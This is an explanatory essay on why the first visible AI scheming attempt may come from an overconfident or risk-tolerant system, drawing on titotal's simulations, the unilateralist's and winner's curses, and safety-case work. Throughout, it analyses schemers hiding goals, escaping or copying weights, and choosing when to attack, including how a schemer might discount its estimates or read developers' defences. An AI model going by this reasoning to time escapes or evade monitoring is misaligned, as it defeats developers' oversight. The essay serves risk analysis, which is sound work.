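# Why the first observed AI scheming may come from the least calibrated system

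## The claim that the first visible scheming will be unrepresentative

AI safety researchers use "scheming" to mean that an AI system pursues goals its developers do not want and hides this from them, in order to gain power or avoid correction. A system that hides this well enough looks the same as one that works as intended, so ordinary testing may not catch it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which a schemer is an AI that performs well in training specifically so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later. Carlsmith, who took the term from Cotra, put the chance of this outcome at roughly 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and was trained with the standard methods of the time.

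A hidden schemer goes unnoticed until it acts, so if many systems could scheme, people will base their idea of scheming on whichever one acts early and fails to hide it. Several writers have argued that this idea will be misleading, because the first system to act is likely to be the one that most overestimates its chances. The argument matters for interpreting the incidents that AI developers reported in 2026, though earlier versions of it date from about 2015.

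### Attempts and the odds of success

An attempt is an act that exposes a schemer if it fails, such as an escape from the developer's computers, an act of sabotage, or a bid for control. Behaving well to keep the option open is not an attempt, and a schemer gives up little by doing so. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), divides a rogue AI's behavior into a scheming phase, in which it gathers resources and knowledge, and an attacking phase, in which it reveals itself. Choosing when to attack is a hard forecasting problem. The AI has to predict how people will respond and whether its own engineering will work, and it cannot run many experiments because an experiment may give it away. It also cannot wait forever, because a rival AI with different goals may arrive, or the developers may shut it down or discover its plans.

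How well a forecaster handles such problems depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the odds they give match how often the predicted events happen. If a weather forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, she is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them and poorly calibrated if it rains on forty, however much meteorology she knows. An AI is overconfident when it overestimates its chances of success, for example by putting its odds at 80 percent for a type of escape that succeeds one time in five. If it acts only when it expects to win, we can infer that expectation from the act, even if the AI never states its odds.

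"Least calibrated" is ambiguous. A weather forecaster could be badly calibrated because she always adds twenty points to the true chance of rain, or because she announces 90 percent one morning and 30 percent another in the same conditions, even if she is right on average. Inconsistent estimates can lead a system to act just as optimistic ones can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each have a true 50 percent chance of escaping, and each acts only if its own estimate passes 80 percent. The first always estimates 60 percent, so it never acts. The second is right on average, but its estimates scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 15 points. About one estimate in 44 then passes 80, and if the system considers the question afresh on a hundred occasions, the chance that it acts at least once is about 90 percent. Any first attempt would therefore come from the erratic system,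 although the steady one is more overconfident by any ordinary measure.

An AI that knows its chances are poor may still act if it puts an enormous value on winning or expects its developers to replace it soon. titotal gives the example of an AI that maximises expected value and attacks at odds of a million to one because the prize is so large. Such an AI could be perfectly calibrated. An early, hopeless attempt may therefore come from bad judgement or from a willingness to accept long odds, and someone who sees only the failure will have trouble telling which.

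### Two filters

The claim that the first visible attempt will be unrepresentative has three steps, and it is possible to accept one without the next.

1. Early attempts come mostly from the optimistic end of a range of systems. This selection is the attempt filter.
2. Among the attempts that systems make, people notice mostly those by the systems that are worst at hiding. This selection is the visibility filter.
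3. The first incident that people recognise as scheming is therefore a poor sample of all schemers.

The attempt filter works even if most systems judge their readiness well. If a thousand schemers each guess when they will be ready to strike, and nearly all guess about right, the date of the first strike still depends on the few earliest guesses. titotal simulated this effect. It is related to the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many actors can take a step alone and whoever most overrates the step takes it. The filter has less effect when there are few schemers or when their estimates barely differ.

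The visibility filter applies after a system has acted. A careful schemer that copies itself to an outside server and leaves no trace adds nothing to the public record, while a clumsy one leaves logs or frightens the person it was trying to persuade. The filters may reinforce each other, because titotal expects worse forecasters to be worse at the attack as well, in which case the system that acts early is also more likely to be caught. This is a plausible assumption, but a system could overestimate its chances and still be good at hiding what it did.

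The crudest attempts at scheming may also go unrecorded, because people have to recognise an attempt as scheming as well as notice it. In an imagined history by titotal, people mistake the first AI escapes for badly written malware, and dismiss the first chatbots that beg to be let out because they are so inept. If events went like that, the first attempt to alarm anyone would come from a somewhat more capable system, competent enough to look dangerous but clumsy enough to fail. That attempt would still be unrepresentative, but it wouldn't come from the least competent schemer.

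The first apparent scheming may not come from a schemer at all. Carlsmith points out that an AI which cares only about the reward on its current task can fake good behaviour, or even try to escape, to get that reward. titotal adds that a well-meaning but incompetent system could kill people by accident, and the public might react much as it would to a rebellion. Observers can therefore record an incident as scheming when the system had no longer-term plan to hide.

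### Models, copies and contexts

Both filters require variety, some of which comes from differences between models. Companies train on different data with different methods, and each releases multiple versions. titotal counts versions as separate AIs, so there can be many possible early attackers even with only a few companies.

One model also runs as many copies at once. The copies share the same weights (the numbers learned in training), but they usually sample their outputs randomly and accumulate different histories, so one copy might decide on an attempt that the others would reject. How often that happens matters a great deal, because a thousand copies that always reach the same decision count as a single system for the attempt filter.

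Finally, copies of a model differ in deployment context, meaning the task, tools, instructions and oversight each one has. A copy with wide access to a company's servers and little supervision may find an opportunity to scheme that a copy answering questions about recipes never comes across. Attempts would therefore be uneven across copies even if their judgement were identical.

An incident can be unrepresentative because the model is unusual or because its situation is. If models differ in judgement, an incident with one company's model is weak evidence about another company's. If only the situations differ, everybody else is using the same model, and we should expect another copy in the same situation to behave similarly.

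### From the sordid stumble to the winner's curse

The idea grew out of a dispute about whether a single AI would ever give itself away. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build general AI, replied in a review (Goertzel 2015) that nobody can rule this out in principle but that there is no reason to expect it to be especially likely. In an essay on the website of the IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, he argued that an AI with little computing power to spare will find it much easier to hold human values than to fake them if its teachers instil those values consistently as it grows from below human level to human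 level, because a web of lies quickly gets complicated.

On this view, an AI with bad values would show them before it could conceal them, a scenario called the "sordid stumble". It is unclear who coined the phrase. Trazzi (2018) used it in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* as the name of Goertzel's view, while the glossary entry in LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* lists it as a term people sometimes use, without attribution. Trazzi referred readers to *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017), which modeled the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel quantitatively and found that the choice of expert could greatly change the estimated risk of catastrophe.

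The sordid stumble concerns a single developing system whose skill at deceiving lags behind its bad values. Unlike the claim about filters, it doesn't involve many competing systems or miscalculated odds. It is closest to the visibility filter, since the AI gets caught by hiding badly.

Trazzi contributed a small computer game in which a program controls a character who can earn points honestly while a shopkeeper watches, or kill the shopkeeper and take points freely from a machine. Each round lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, the character's bow kills only half the time, and a failed shot loses ten points; after that, a better bow always kills. By 2,000 rounds, the program had learned to behave well with the weak bow and to kill the shopkeeper every time with the strong one. That looks like a treacherous turn, but a commenter objected that the program had learned its timing by misbehaving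 over many rounds, which is closer to what Goertzel predicted. A defender of the demonstration suggested treating the earlier rounds as rehearsals inside the agent's head. A schemer that can rehearse may learn to wait before anyone sees it fail, whereas one that can't makes its first attempt with an untested estimate of its chances.

A 2023 blog post extended the argument from one system to many. It considers how selection would shape the first serious attempt at world takeover by an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). The post assumes that AI comes to exceed any single person through advances like those of the previous decade, at no more than about five times the earlier pace, so there is no sudden jump in capability. It also assumes that there are many leading AIs, at least as varied as those of 2023, and that they are not much more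 averse to risk than people are. From this variety, it infers that leading systems will differ widely in how wisely they assess their own abilities. Under mildly pessimistic assumptions about their goals, it concludes that an AI that wrongly believes it can conquer the world will exist, and act, before one that can.

A very clever system might blunder like this because it gets too little feedback on some tasks. The author pictured something like a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual resources. It would be good at tasks where it can learn from results, such as swaying public opinion, and worse at war, which depends on causal models that are hard to test. It might rely on indirect evidence, such as other people's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build advanced nanotechnology. The author accepted the objection that an AGI would know its limits, given enough time to mature, but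 replied that competition with other AGIs could force it to move early. Human experience also suggests that calibration and ability are only loosely related.

The author's gut estimate, given the assumptions about pace and variety, was a chance of over 10 percent that something like this happens. That estimate is for a bid to take over the world, so it is little guide to smaller attempts such as a single escape. An unrepresentative attacker could still do harm, and the author's list of possible outcomes ranged from a useful alarm, through a setback of a century, to a lifeless Earth.

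One reader doubted that a system that smart would misjudge its odds so badly, and thought training would weed out poorly calibrated systems, for instance by letting them lose money on the stock market. The reader thought an early attempt would more likely come from an AI that knew its odds were bad and gambled anyway. The reader also noted that the size of the effect would depend on whether there were five potential attackers or five hundred. The argument about training is stronger for forecasts that training can score than for a takeover, which was the blog post's subject and which no training environment can score realistically.

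titotal reached a similar conclusion in January 2024 and gave it its most memorable name. Leeroy Jenkins is a player in a staged *World of Warcraft* video who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed. The AI equivalent is a warning shot, a failed attack that tells people dangerous AIs exist without destroying them. To show that a capable system can still be a fool, the post describes a computer upload of an imaginary bricklayer who believes the Earth is flat. The upload would count as an AGI and might be worth a fortune to the building trade, and it would be terrible at conquering the world. titotal concedes that the argument fails if capability leaps from harmless to world-destroying too quickly for anything to fail in between, which is the possibility the 2023 post had assumed away.

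The post also links the number of warning shots to the number of schemers. Many failed attacks should occur if hostile AIs are common, while few will occur if they are rare, and plenty of well-behaved AIs will then be available to help. A quiet period would therefore be good news, provided that failures are visible. If the visibility filter is strong, it could also mean that attempts are going unnoticed or that schemers judge their odds well enough to wait.

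Writers far more pessimistic than titotal agree about which kind of AI would cause a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, argues that a disaster that leaves people able to respond would almost necessarily come from "a much dumber AI" than the kind that could kill everyone. The page therefore advises against waiting for a clear warning, whereas titotal expects a run of failed attacks to prompt governments to act.

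In a later forum thread, a commenter described the same pattern as a winner's curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the lot's value. Similarly, the commenter expected the first attempts to come from the models that most overestimated their chances, and expected these to be less able models too. The reply disputed the comparison. Bidders who know about the curse can correct for it, and AI companies are also trying, moderately hard, to stop attempts before they happen. The better they are at this, the later an attempt will get past them and the more capable the AI behind it will be. An AI that thinks strategically would wait longer still. But a blocked attempt can also serve as a warning if the company recognises what it stopped and tells others.

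## Mathematical models of who acts first

Three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the winner's curse in 1971, after noticing that the sites their company won at auction usually held less oil than they had hoped. A company wins the sites where its geologists were most optimistic, so it will be disappointed by what it buys even if its estimates are right on average (Fortune, 2025). The economist Richard Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, described a classroom version in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins. The average bid will very probably be well below the jar's value, because people dislike risk, but the winning bid will very probably be above it. A group can therefore be cautious on average and still have an overoptimistic winner.

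### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extended the idea from auctions to any action that one member of a group can take alone. One example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and one person was enough to start a plague.

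In this model, N agents are each considering the same step. Its true value, V*, is the same whoever takes it, and none of them knows it. Each agent's estimate is V* plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors, and the agent takes the step if the estimate is above zero. All of them care only about the common good, so they disagree only because their errors differ.

Suppose the step is harmful, so V* is negative. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, one agent correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). All N hold back with that probability multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that someone goes ahead is

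$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a lone agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about half with four agents and 97 percent with twenty. Even if each agent has only a 1 percent chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, at least one acts 4.9 percent of the time with 5 agents and 99.3 percent of the time with 500.

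None of the agents is biased. As the group grows, the average of its estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further away, and the highest estimate decides whether anyone acts. In the notes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treated a general tendency to optimism as a separate problem, since it makes even a single agent likely to go wrong. They also proved that the chance of a mistaken step approaches certainty as agents are added, unless errors have a maximum size and the step is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look worthwhile. For AI, the number of systems would therefore stop mattering if a developer's defences were so strong that even the most mistaken system could not believe it would get past them. The formula also requires independent errors, which copies of a single model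 may not have.

### Remedies, and how much they matter

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which agents who care about the common good should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They described three ways to do this. In the collective deliberation model, agents share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. In the meta-rationality model, each agent works out what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, and acts on that lower figure. In the moral deference model, agents keep their own opinions but follow a rule, such as an existing law or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, because tall people are no more likely to be optimists.

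Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions already keep the curse under control in many situations. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because many later stages of testing exist to catch them. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and counted future AI as all three. His drug example is a reasonable picture of what a developer's monitoring might do to AI schemers, since later checks limit the damage an optimist can cause, although the optimist still acts first.

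### When the actors want different things

Schemers with different goals do not fit the model's assumption that everyone cares about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013 that a self-interested agent can make the wrong decision for the group either because it overestimates what it will gain or because it gains at the others' expense. Only the first is a mistake, so an AI that escapes and ruins every other schemer's chances may have judged its own interests correctly. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending people who act alone, similarly argued that without a shared idea of the common good, the model no longer implies that the step will be taken too often.

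The remedies also mostly fail for schemers. Schemers that shared information would risk exposing one another, and a schemer has little reason to accept a vote by rivals with different goals. The only remedy a schemer can apply alone is to discount its own estimate.

One schemer's failure can also make it harder for others to succeed. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, considers the risk that one of many AI subsystems causes a catastrophe on its own. If developers catch one system competently trying to copy its weights out of the company, they will probably watch all similar systems more closely. The paper therefore estimates the risk as roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and that developers detect every failure.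 Ten independent attempts would include at least one success 65 percent of the time. If the attempts happen one at a time and developers shut down all similar systems after the first failure, the risk falls to 10 percent, regardless of the number of systems.

A population of schemers therefore has something in common with a criminal cartel, another example in the 2013 paper. Any mafia boss can destroy the cartel by withdrawing, and society may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. If schemers depend on developers staying unsuspicious, every schemer has to hold back. The curse makes that unlikely, which may be good for everyone else.

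*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build AGI, each afraid that the other will cause a disaster. If a developer believes its own safety work is better than its rival's, a greater fear of disaster lowers the threshold at which it moves first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that, among several advanced AIs, one that expects to gain from confrontation is enough to rule out a peaceful equilibrium, but its formal results cover only one AI and one human.

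### Which system goes first

The unilateralist's formula gives the chance that somebody acts, but it does not identify who. For that, suppose each system has a steady rate of attempts, λ, measured as its chance of making one in a given month. If the systems act independently, the chance that system i is the first is its rate divided by the sum of everyone's rates:

$$P(i \text{ is first}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_N}$$

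If time is divided into moments so short that two attempts almost never fall in the same one, a system's chance of acting in each moment is proportional to its rate of attempts. The chance that a particular system makes the first attempt is therefore its rate divided by the sum of all the systems' rates.

If 990 of 1,000 schemers each act at a rate of 0.01 percent a month and the other 10 each act at a rate of 5 percent, the cautious group has a combined rate of 9.9 percent a month and the reckless group has a combined rate of 50 percent. The ten reckless systems therefore make the first attempt about 83 percent of the time, although they are only 1 percent of the population. They also shorten the average wait for a first attempt from about 10 months to about 1.7 months.

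The result depends on how many cautious systems there are. With 5,000 of them, the cautious and reckless groups would be equally likely to produce the first attempt. With 99,000, the ten reckless systems would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. A reckless minority is likely to produce the first attempt only if its members' rate of attempts is high enough to make up for their small number.

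Under this formula, every later attempt is as likely as the first to come from the reckless ten, unless developers remove the systems they catch or the remaining systems change their behaviour. If developers removed all ten, the cautious majority would make about one attempt every ten months. Real rates would also change as systems became more capable, which simulations of timing can represent better than a fixed rate.

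A high rate of escape attempts does not prove that a system has bad judgement, because the rate is the number of opportunities it gets in a given period multiplied by the probability that it takes each one. Suppose that, of 1,000 systems, 990 each get one chance to escape every five years and the other ten each get about eight a month. The ten would then attempt escape about 500 times as often as the others, even if all 1,000 judged every opportunity in the same way.

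### Four reasons to act early

Systems that meet the same opportunities can still differ in readiness for reasons unrelated to calibration. Suppose a schemer places a value W on a successful attempt, C on failing and being exposed, and S on continuing to behave well for now. If it maximises expected value and thinks its chance of success is p, it acts when pW + (1 − p)C is greater than S, which means when

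$$p > \frac{S - C}{W - C}$$

A schemer that values success at 100, exposure at 0 and waiting at 40 needs a 40 percent chance of success before it will act. One that expects its developers to replace it next week might value waiting at only 5, so it needs only a 5 percent chance. A third system might have the same prospects as the first but enjoy risk, and treat success as a little over six times as good as waiting instead of two and a half times, so it would act at 16 percent. The table shows four systems that all choose to act under these assumptions.

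| Why it acts early | True chance of success | Its own estimate | Chance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overrates its odds | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| It tolerates risk | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| It has little to lose | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| It really is able | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Only the system in the top row is miscalibrated. If the four kinds were equally common among early actors, about 30 percent of failed attempts would come from overconfident systems, 59 percent from the two kinds that correctly estimated that their chances were poor, and 11 percent from able systems that were unlucky. The proportions are invented, but they show why a hopeless attempt is weak evidence of overconfidence unless there is also other evidence, such as what the system wrote while planning.

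Risk tolerance is especially hard to rule out because the same selection effect favors it. If schemers differ in how much risk they accept, the first to act will tend to be the boldest, and if they differ in their estimates, the first will tend to be the most optimistic. If they differ in both, the first to act will probably be somewhat bold and somewhat optimistic, and may not be extreme in either.

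### Separating error from ability

In the unilateralist's curse model, an action has the same value whoever takes it, so the model cannot be used to infer whether the first actor is capable. The most optimistic agent has, by definition, made the largest upward error. Escaping from a company's computers is different, because a more skilled system has a better chance of succeeding.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a related problem in decision analysis, in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a typical error of one unit. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 units too high on average. With 100 such options it would be about 2.5 units too high, and with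 1,000 about 3.2. In a correction published in 2007, Smith and Winkler fixed a fault in their simulation but kept the finding that this overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be best.

The same reasoning applies to schemers. Suppose that all of them need the same odds before they act, and that their estimates rise together as AI improves, so the system with the highest estimate acts first. Suppose also that each estimate is the system's true ability plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. The share of the first actor's apparent lead over the average system that comes from error is then

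$$\frac{\text{variance of errors}}{\text{variance of errors} + \text{variance of abilities}}$$

on average. It is one half when the two variances are equal. If errors typically have a third of the spread of abilities, the share falls to a tenth, and if they have three times the spread, it rises to nine tenths.

Suppose 100 schemers have an average ability to escape of 50 points, and both their ability and the error in their self-estimates have a standard deviation of 10. If the schemer with the highest self-estimate acts first, that estimate will be about 85 on average. Roughly half of the 35-point gap above the mean is error, so the first actor seriously overrates itself. The other half is ability, so it is also much more able than the average schemer. This weakens the suggestion that less capable systems will act first, which requires the further assumption that weaker systems make larger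 or more optimistic errors. titotal expects this, but the formula does not include it.

The first system to act may not be the least calibrated. With two schemers, if ability and estimation error have equal variance, the one with the higher estimate has the more optimistic error three times out of four. As more systems join, the one with the highest estimate is less often the most overconfident, because there are more ways for a moderately overconfident system with high ability to exceed the most overconfident one's estimate. It is therefore safer to conclude that the first to act will probably be overconfident than that it will be the least calibrated, unless the systems hardly differ in ability.

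The dispute over whether the unilateralist's curse is mostly good depends partly on the same ratio. The essay defending unilateral action points to people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alert to be false, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, whose judgement differed from their colleagues' because it was better. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that lone dissenters have often brought progress, but suggested that people may remember the successes more readily than the failures. The essay also argues that conformity and fear of punishment already hold most people back, so those who still act may have unusually good reasons. Optimists are still more likely to act, but these points give a reason to think that, among people, more of the optimism may have been justified.

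### Correcting for the curse

An actor that understands the problem can correct for it. If it knows that errors and abilities vary by equal amounts, it can move its estimate of its own ability halfway to the average before deciding whether to act. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which pull an estimate towards the estimator's prior expectation. If every schemer adjusted correctly, the first to act would no longer overrate itself on average, and the attempt filter would select for ability, boldness and opportunity instead.

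In the unilateralist's model, agents should further discount their estimates as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the thresholds for acting when the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and the average step has a value of zero. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. Each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

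*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the reason for this caution from an older result about juries. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, so the agent should estimate the value of acting in that case. Suppose three researchers must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each one's impression of it is right 75 percent of the time. If each follows their own impression, a researcher who likes the paper changes the outcome only if the other two dislike it. With one favourable impression and two unfavourable ones, the chance that publishing is good is 25 percent, so this researcher should not publish.

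If everybody stays silent whatever their impression, however, silence carries no information, and a researcher who likes the paper should publish it after all. The stable solution is for researchers who like the paper to publish it at random some of the time. With 15 researchers, each one who likes it publishes about 15 percent of the time. In this example, a harmful paper then appears about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone simply follows their first impression. A good paper goes unpublished about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would do far better, with an error rate under 2 percent. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a more general result for agents with the same preferences who cannot communicate. If they all adopt the best strategy they can share, none of them can do better by departing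 from it alone. Copies of one model with the same goals come closest to meeting those conditions.

Schemers with different goals cannot use the argument so directly, because it matters to each of them who succeeds. But they all face the same defences, and none knows how good those defences are. If a hundred similar systems have had the chance to escape and none has tried, a schemer could infer that the others found the defences stronger than it did. However, it can learn nothing about the defences from the inaction of systems that never wanted to escape, and it may not know how many others want to, or whether any have already escaped undetected.

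Knowing about the curse is also easier than correcting for it. Thaler noted that rational bidders would never suffer from the winner's curse, but that the best bid is hard to work out, so whether real bidders manage it is an open question. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. Such firms can bid many times and compare what they paid with what they got, but a schemer that is shut down after its first failure cannot learn from its own failures.

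## Simulated first attacks and the case that no early attempt will fail

Unlike a bidder, a schemer has to decide when to act as well as whether to, because its prospects improve while it prepares. titotal wrote several small simulations to see how badly the first attacker would misjudge when to attack, and offered them as illustrations rather than predictions.

### A thousand guesses at one date

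In the simplest simulation, a thousand hostile AIs exist from the start, and each plans to attack once it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Reaching that point takes ten years' worth of resources, but the AIs don't know this and each has to guess. The guesses follow a bell curve centred on ten years with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks after the number of years it guessed, so the lowest of the thousand guesses sets the date of the first attack.

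titotal ran this many times. The first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never got close to ten. The AIs were not bad forecasters as a group, since their average guess was right, and titotal thinks human estimates on similar questions vary much more.

Anyone can check this result without a simulation. The lowest of three draws from a bell curve is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations below the centre. For ten draws the average is 1.54 below, and for a thousand it is 3.24 below. With a standard deviation of two years, the first attack therefore comes on average at 8.3 years with three schemers, 6.9 with ten and 3.5 with a thousand.

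The average of 3.5 years is a little lower than titotal's 3.8 because titotal reported the mode, or most common result, and the distribution is lopsided. The first attack comes before 2.6 years in about one run in ten, since only one AI has to guess very low. It comes after five years, which is equally far from the mode, in about one run in 500, since all thousand AIs have to avoid guessing low. The very early attacks lower the average but not the mode.

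| Schemers | Most common first attack, as titotal reported it | Most common, calculated | Average, calculated | Chance that the first attack is on time or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | 3.8 years | 3.5 years | effectively zero |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 7.2 years | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | no figure | 8.5 years | 8.3 years | 12.5% |

The small disagreement for ten schemers is probably due to chance. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, and a result of 7.5 years is only about 5 percent less likely than one of 7.2, so random runs could easily produce their tallest bar at 7.5. For three schemers, titotal saw a decent chance that the first attack would be on time and an equal chance that it would be four or more years early. Calculated exactly, the chance of an attack that early is about 7 percent, roughly half the chance of one that is on time or late.

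These simulations give the date of the first attack but not its outcome, and an early attack can still succeed. To use invented numbers, if the chance of winning rises along a smooth S-shaped curve that passes 50 percent at eight years and 80 percent at ten, an attack would succeed about 3 percent of the time at 3.5 years, 32 percent at 6.9 years, and 55 percent at 8.3 years. With a thousand schemers, the first attack would almost certainly be a warning shot, but with only three it would be slightly more likely to succeed than to fail.

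The size of the errors matters as much as the number of schemers. If the standard deviation were six months instead of two years, the first of a thousand attacks would come after 8.4 years on average. If the AIs typically missed by a factor of three in either direction, the first attack would usually come within three or four months. titotal similarly notes that if guesses varied over orders of magnitude, some AI might attack immediately.

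### When better systems arrive later

AI systems appear one after another, so titotal also simulated a series of releases over five years. The time an AI really needs falls from ten years for the earliest systems to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median first attacker was 7.6 years too early.

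Later systems are better at forecasting and fighting, but an earlier system will probably attack before they do. If the time needed falls at a constant rate, the first perfect forecaster to attack is one that appears at the end of the fifth year and attacks at the end of the sixth. A system from the first day needs ten years, but it will attack sooner than that forecaster if it underestimates the time by more than four years, as about 9 percent of such systems do. With thirty systems from the first day, the chance that at least one attacks that early is about 94 percent.

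titotal then looked for a version in which the AIs win, and found one by spreading the releases over fifty years. The time needed fell from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation from ten years to a tenth of a year. In this version, an accurate late system attacked first. When titotal cut the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

The reason becomes clearer if we compare the typical error of the earliest systems with the number of years by which the last system would beat the first if both judged themselves perfectly. The table again assumes that everything improves linearly and that titotal did not change the errors when shortening the requirement.

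| Releases spread over | Years needed, first and last system | Early error | Last system's lead | Lead divided by error | First attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 and 1 | 3 years | 4 years | 1.3 | premature |
| 50 years | 70 and 1 | 10 years | 19 years | 1.9 | premature |
| 50 years | 100 and 1 | 10 years | 49 years | 4.9 | accurate |

At a ratio of 1.9, nearly 3 percent of the earliest systems err by enough to attack before the last one, so a premature attack is likely once there are a few dozen of them. At 4.9, about one in two million does. titotal writes that the AIs win if their capabilities improve quickly and the early errors aren't too large. titotal finds this unlikely, and adds that such a slow timeline would give people longer to discover the plots.

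In the version where the AIs win, the earliest systems have the difficult task of forecasting a century-long project to within about 10 percent. But a weak AI may not need to forecast the date. It could ask each month whether it has an 80 percent chance of winning today, and when its real chance is close to zero, even a poor forecaster should answer no. Small errors only matter once the true odds are near the threshold. On this view, the number of early failures depends on how long AI systems spend in the range where they could plausibly win but probably wouldn't, and how many systems there are during that time.

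### What the result depends on

titotal's simulations treat every guess as independent. If AIs learn from similar data, they may make similar mistakes, and the lowest guess will then be less extreme. Suppose the correlation between any two AIs' errors is 0.9. The first of a thousand attacks would come after about eight years on average, which is about when it would come with four independent schemers. It would also be much less predictable, because a shared error moves all the guesses in the same direction. In about one run in seven, the first attack would come after ten years or more.

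Independent errors in a few systems can be enough to cause an early attack, however. If 990 of the thousand AIs knew the right date exactly and the other ten guessed with the original two-year error, the first attack would come at 6.9 years on average, just as if the ten were alone. The first attack would be premature unless all ten guessed ten years or more, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. Improving the typical schemer's judgement therefore does little to prevent an early attack unless nearly all the schemers improve.

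The AIs in the simulations also ignore one another. titotal can't rule out a cartel of capable AIs that kills the irrational ones before they give everyone away, but thousands of AIs with very different training would find it hard to organise one. Even rational members could not be sure the others were rational, and each could gain a lot by betraying the plot. People might also detect the cartel. AIs that can't restrain their rivals may still react to them, though. In titotal's imagined history, people catch an AI trying to build a secret biological factory, and the news causes several dozen apparently well-behaved systems to go rogue at once because they know people may discover them too. This would produce more failed attempts, but only after the first.

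Every AI also acts at the same 80 percent threshold and uses its own estimate without correcting it. A schemer that understood the problem could add a safety margin. For the first attack to be on time on average, each AI would have to add about six and a half years to its guess in a group of a thousand, or about three years in a group of ten. titotal grants that an AI that waited until it was 99.999 percent sure would probably win even if it attacked too early, but sees no reason to expect every AI to be so cautious.

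### Three skills that may not arrive together

The simulations give each AI a single kind of readiness, measured in years. In a discussion of *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a LessWrong post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo divided readiness into three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one could take over the world now. He argued that all three could improve gradually, with the last two developing before the first. AIs would then hide their intentions and wait until they were likely to win, so the first takeover attempt would succeed.

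Kokotajlo was answering Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, who had argued that if no warning shots happen, the likely reason is a sudden jump in what AIs can do. Kokotajlo's counterexample was a ship's captain who suspects that the crew may mutiny. Even though nothing changes suddenly, the captain will probably get no warning, because the mutineers will keep quiet until morale is low enough, enough of the crew dislike the captain, and enough of them know that the others feel the same.

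The example works for one ship, but in a fleet of a thousand, some crews would misjudge the mood or trust the wrong sailor, and the first mutiny anyone heard of might well be a failure. Kokotajlo's argument therefore requires almost every system that wants to take over, not just the average one, to develop the skill of self-assessment early. This would hold if, as Hubinger thinks, advanced AIs will be so alike that they either all turn on people at once or don't turn at all, since a single crew would then be the right comparison.

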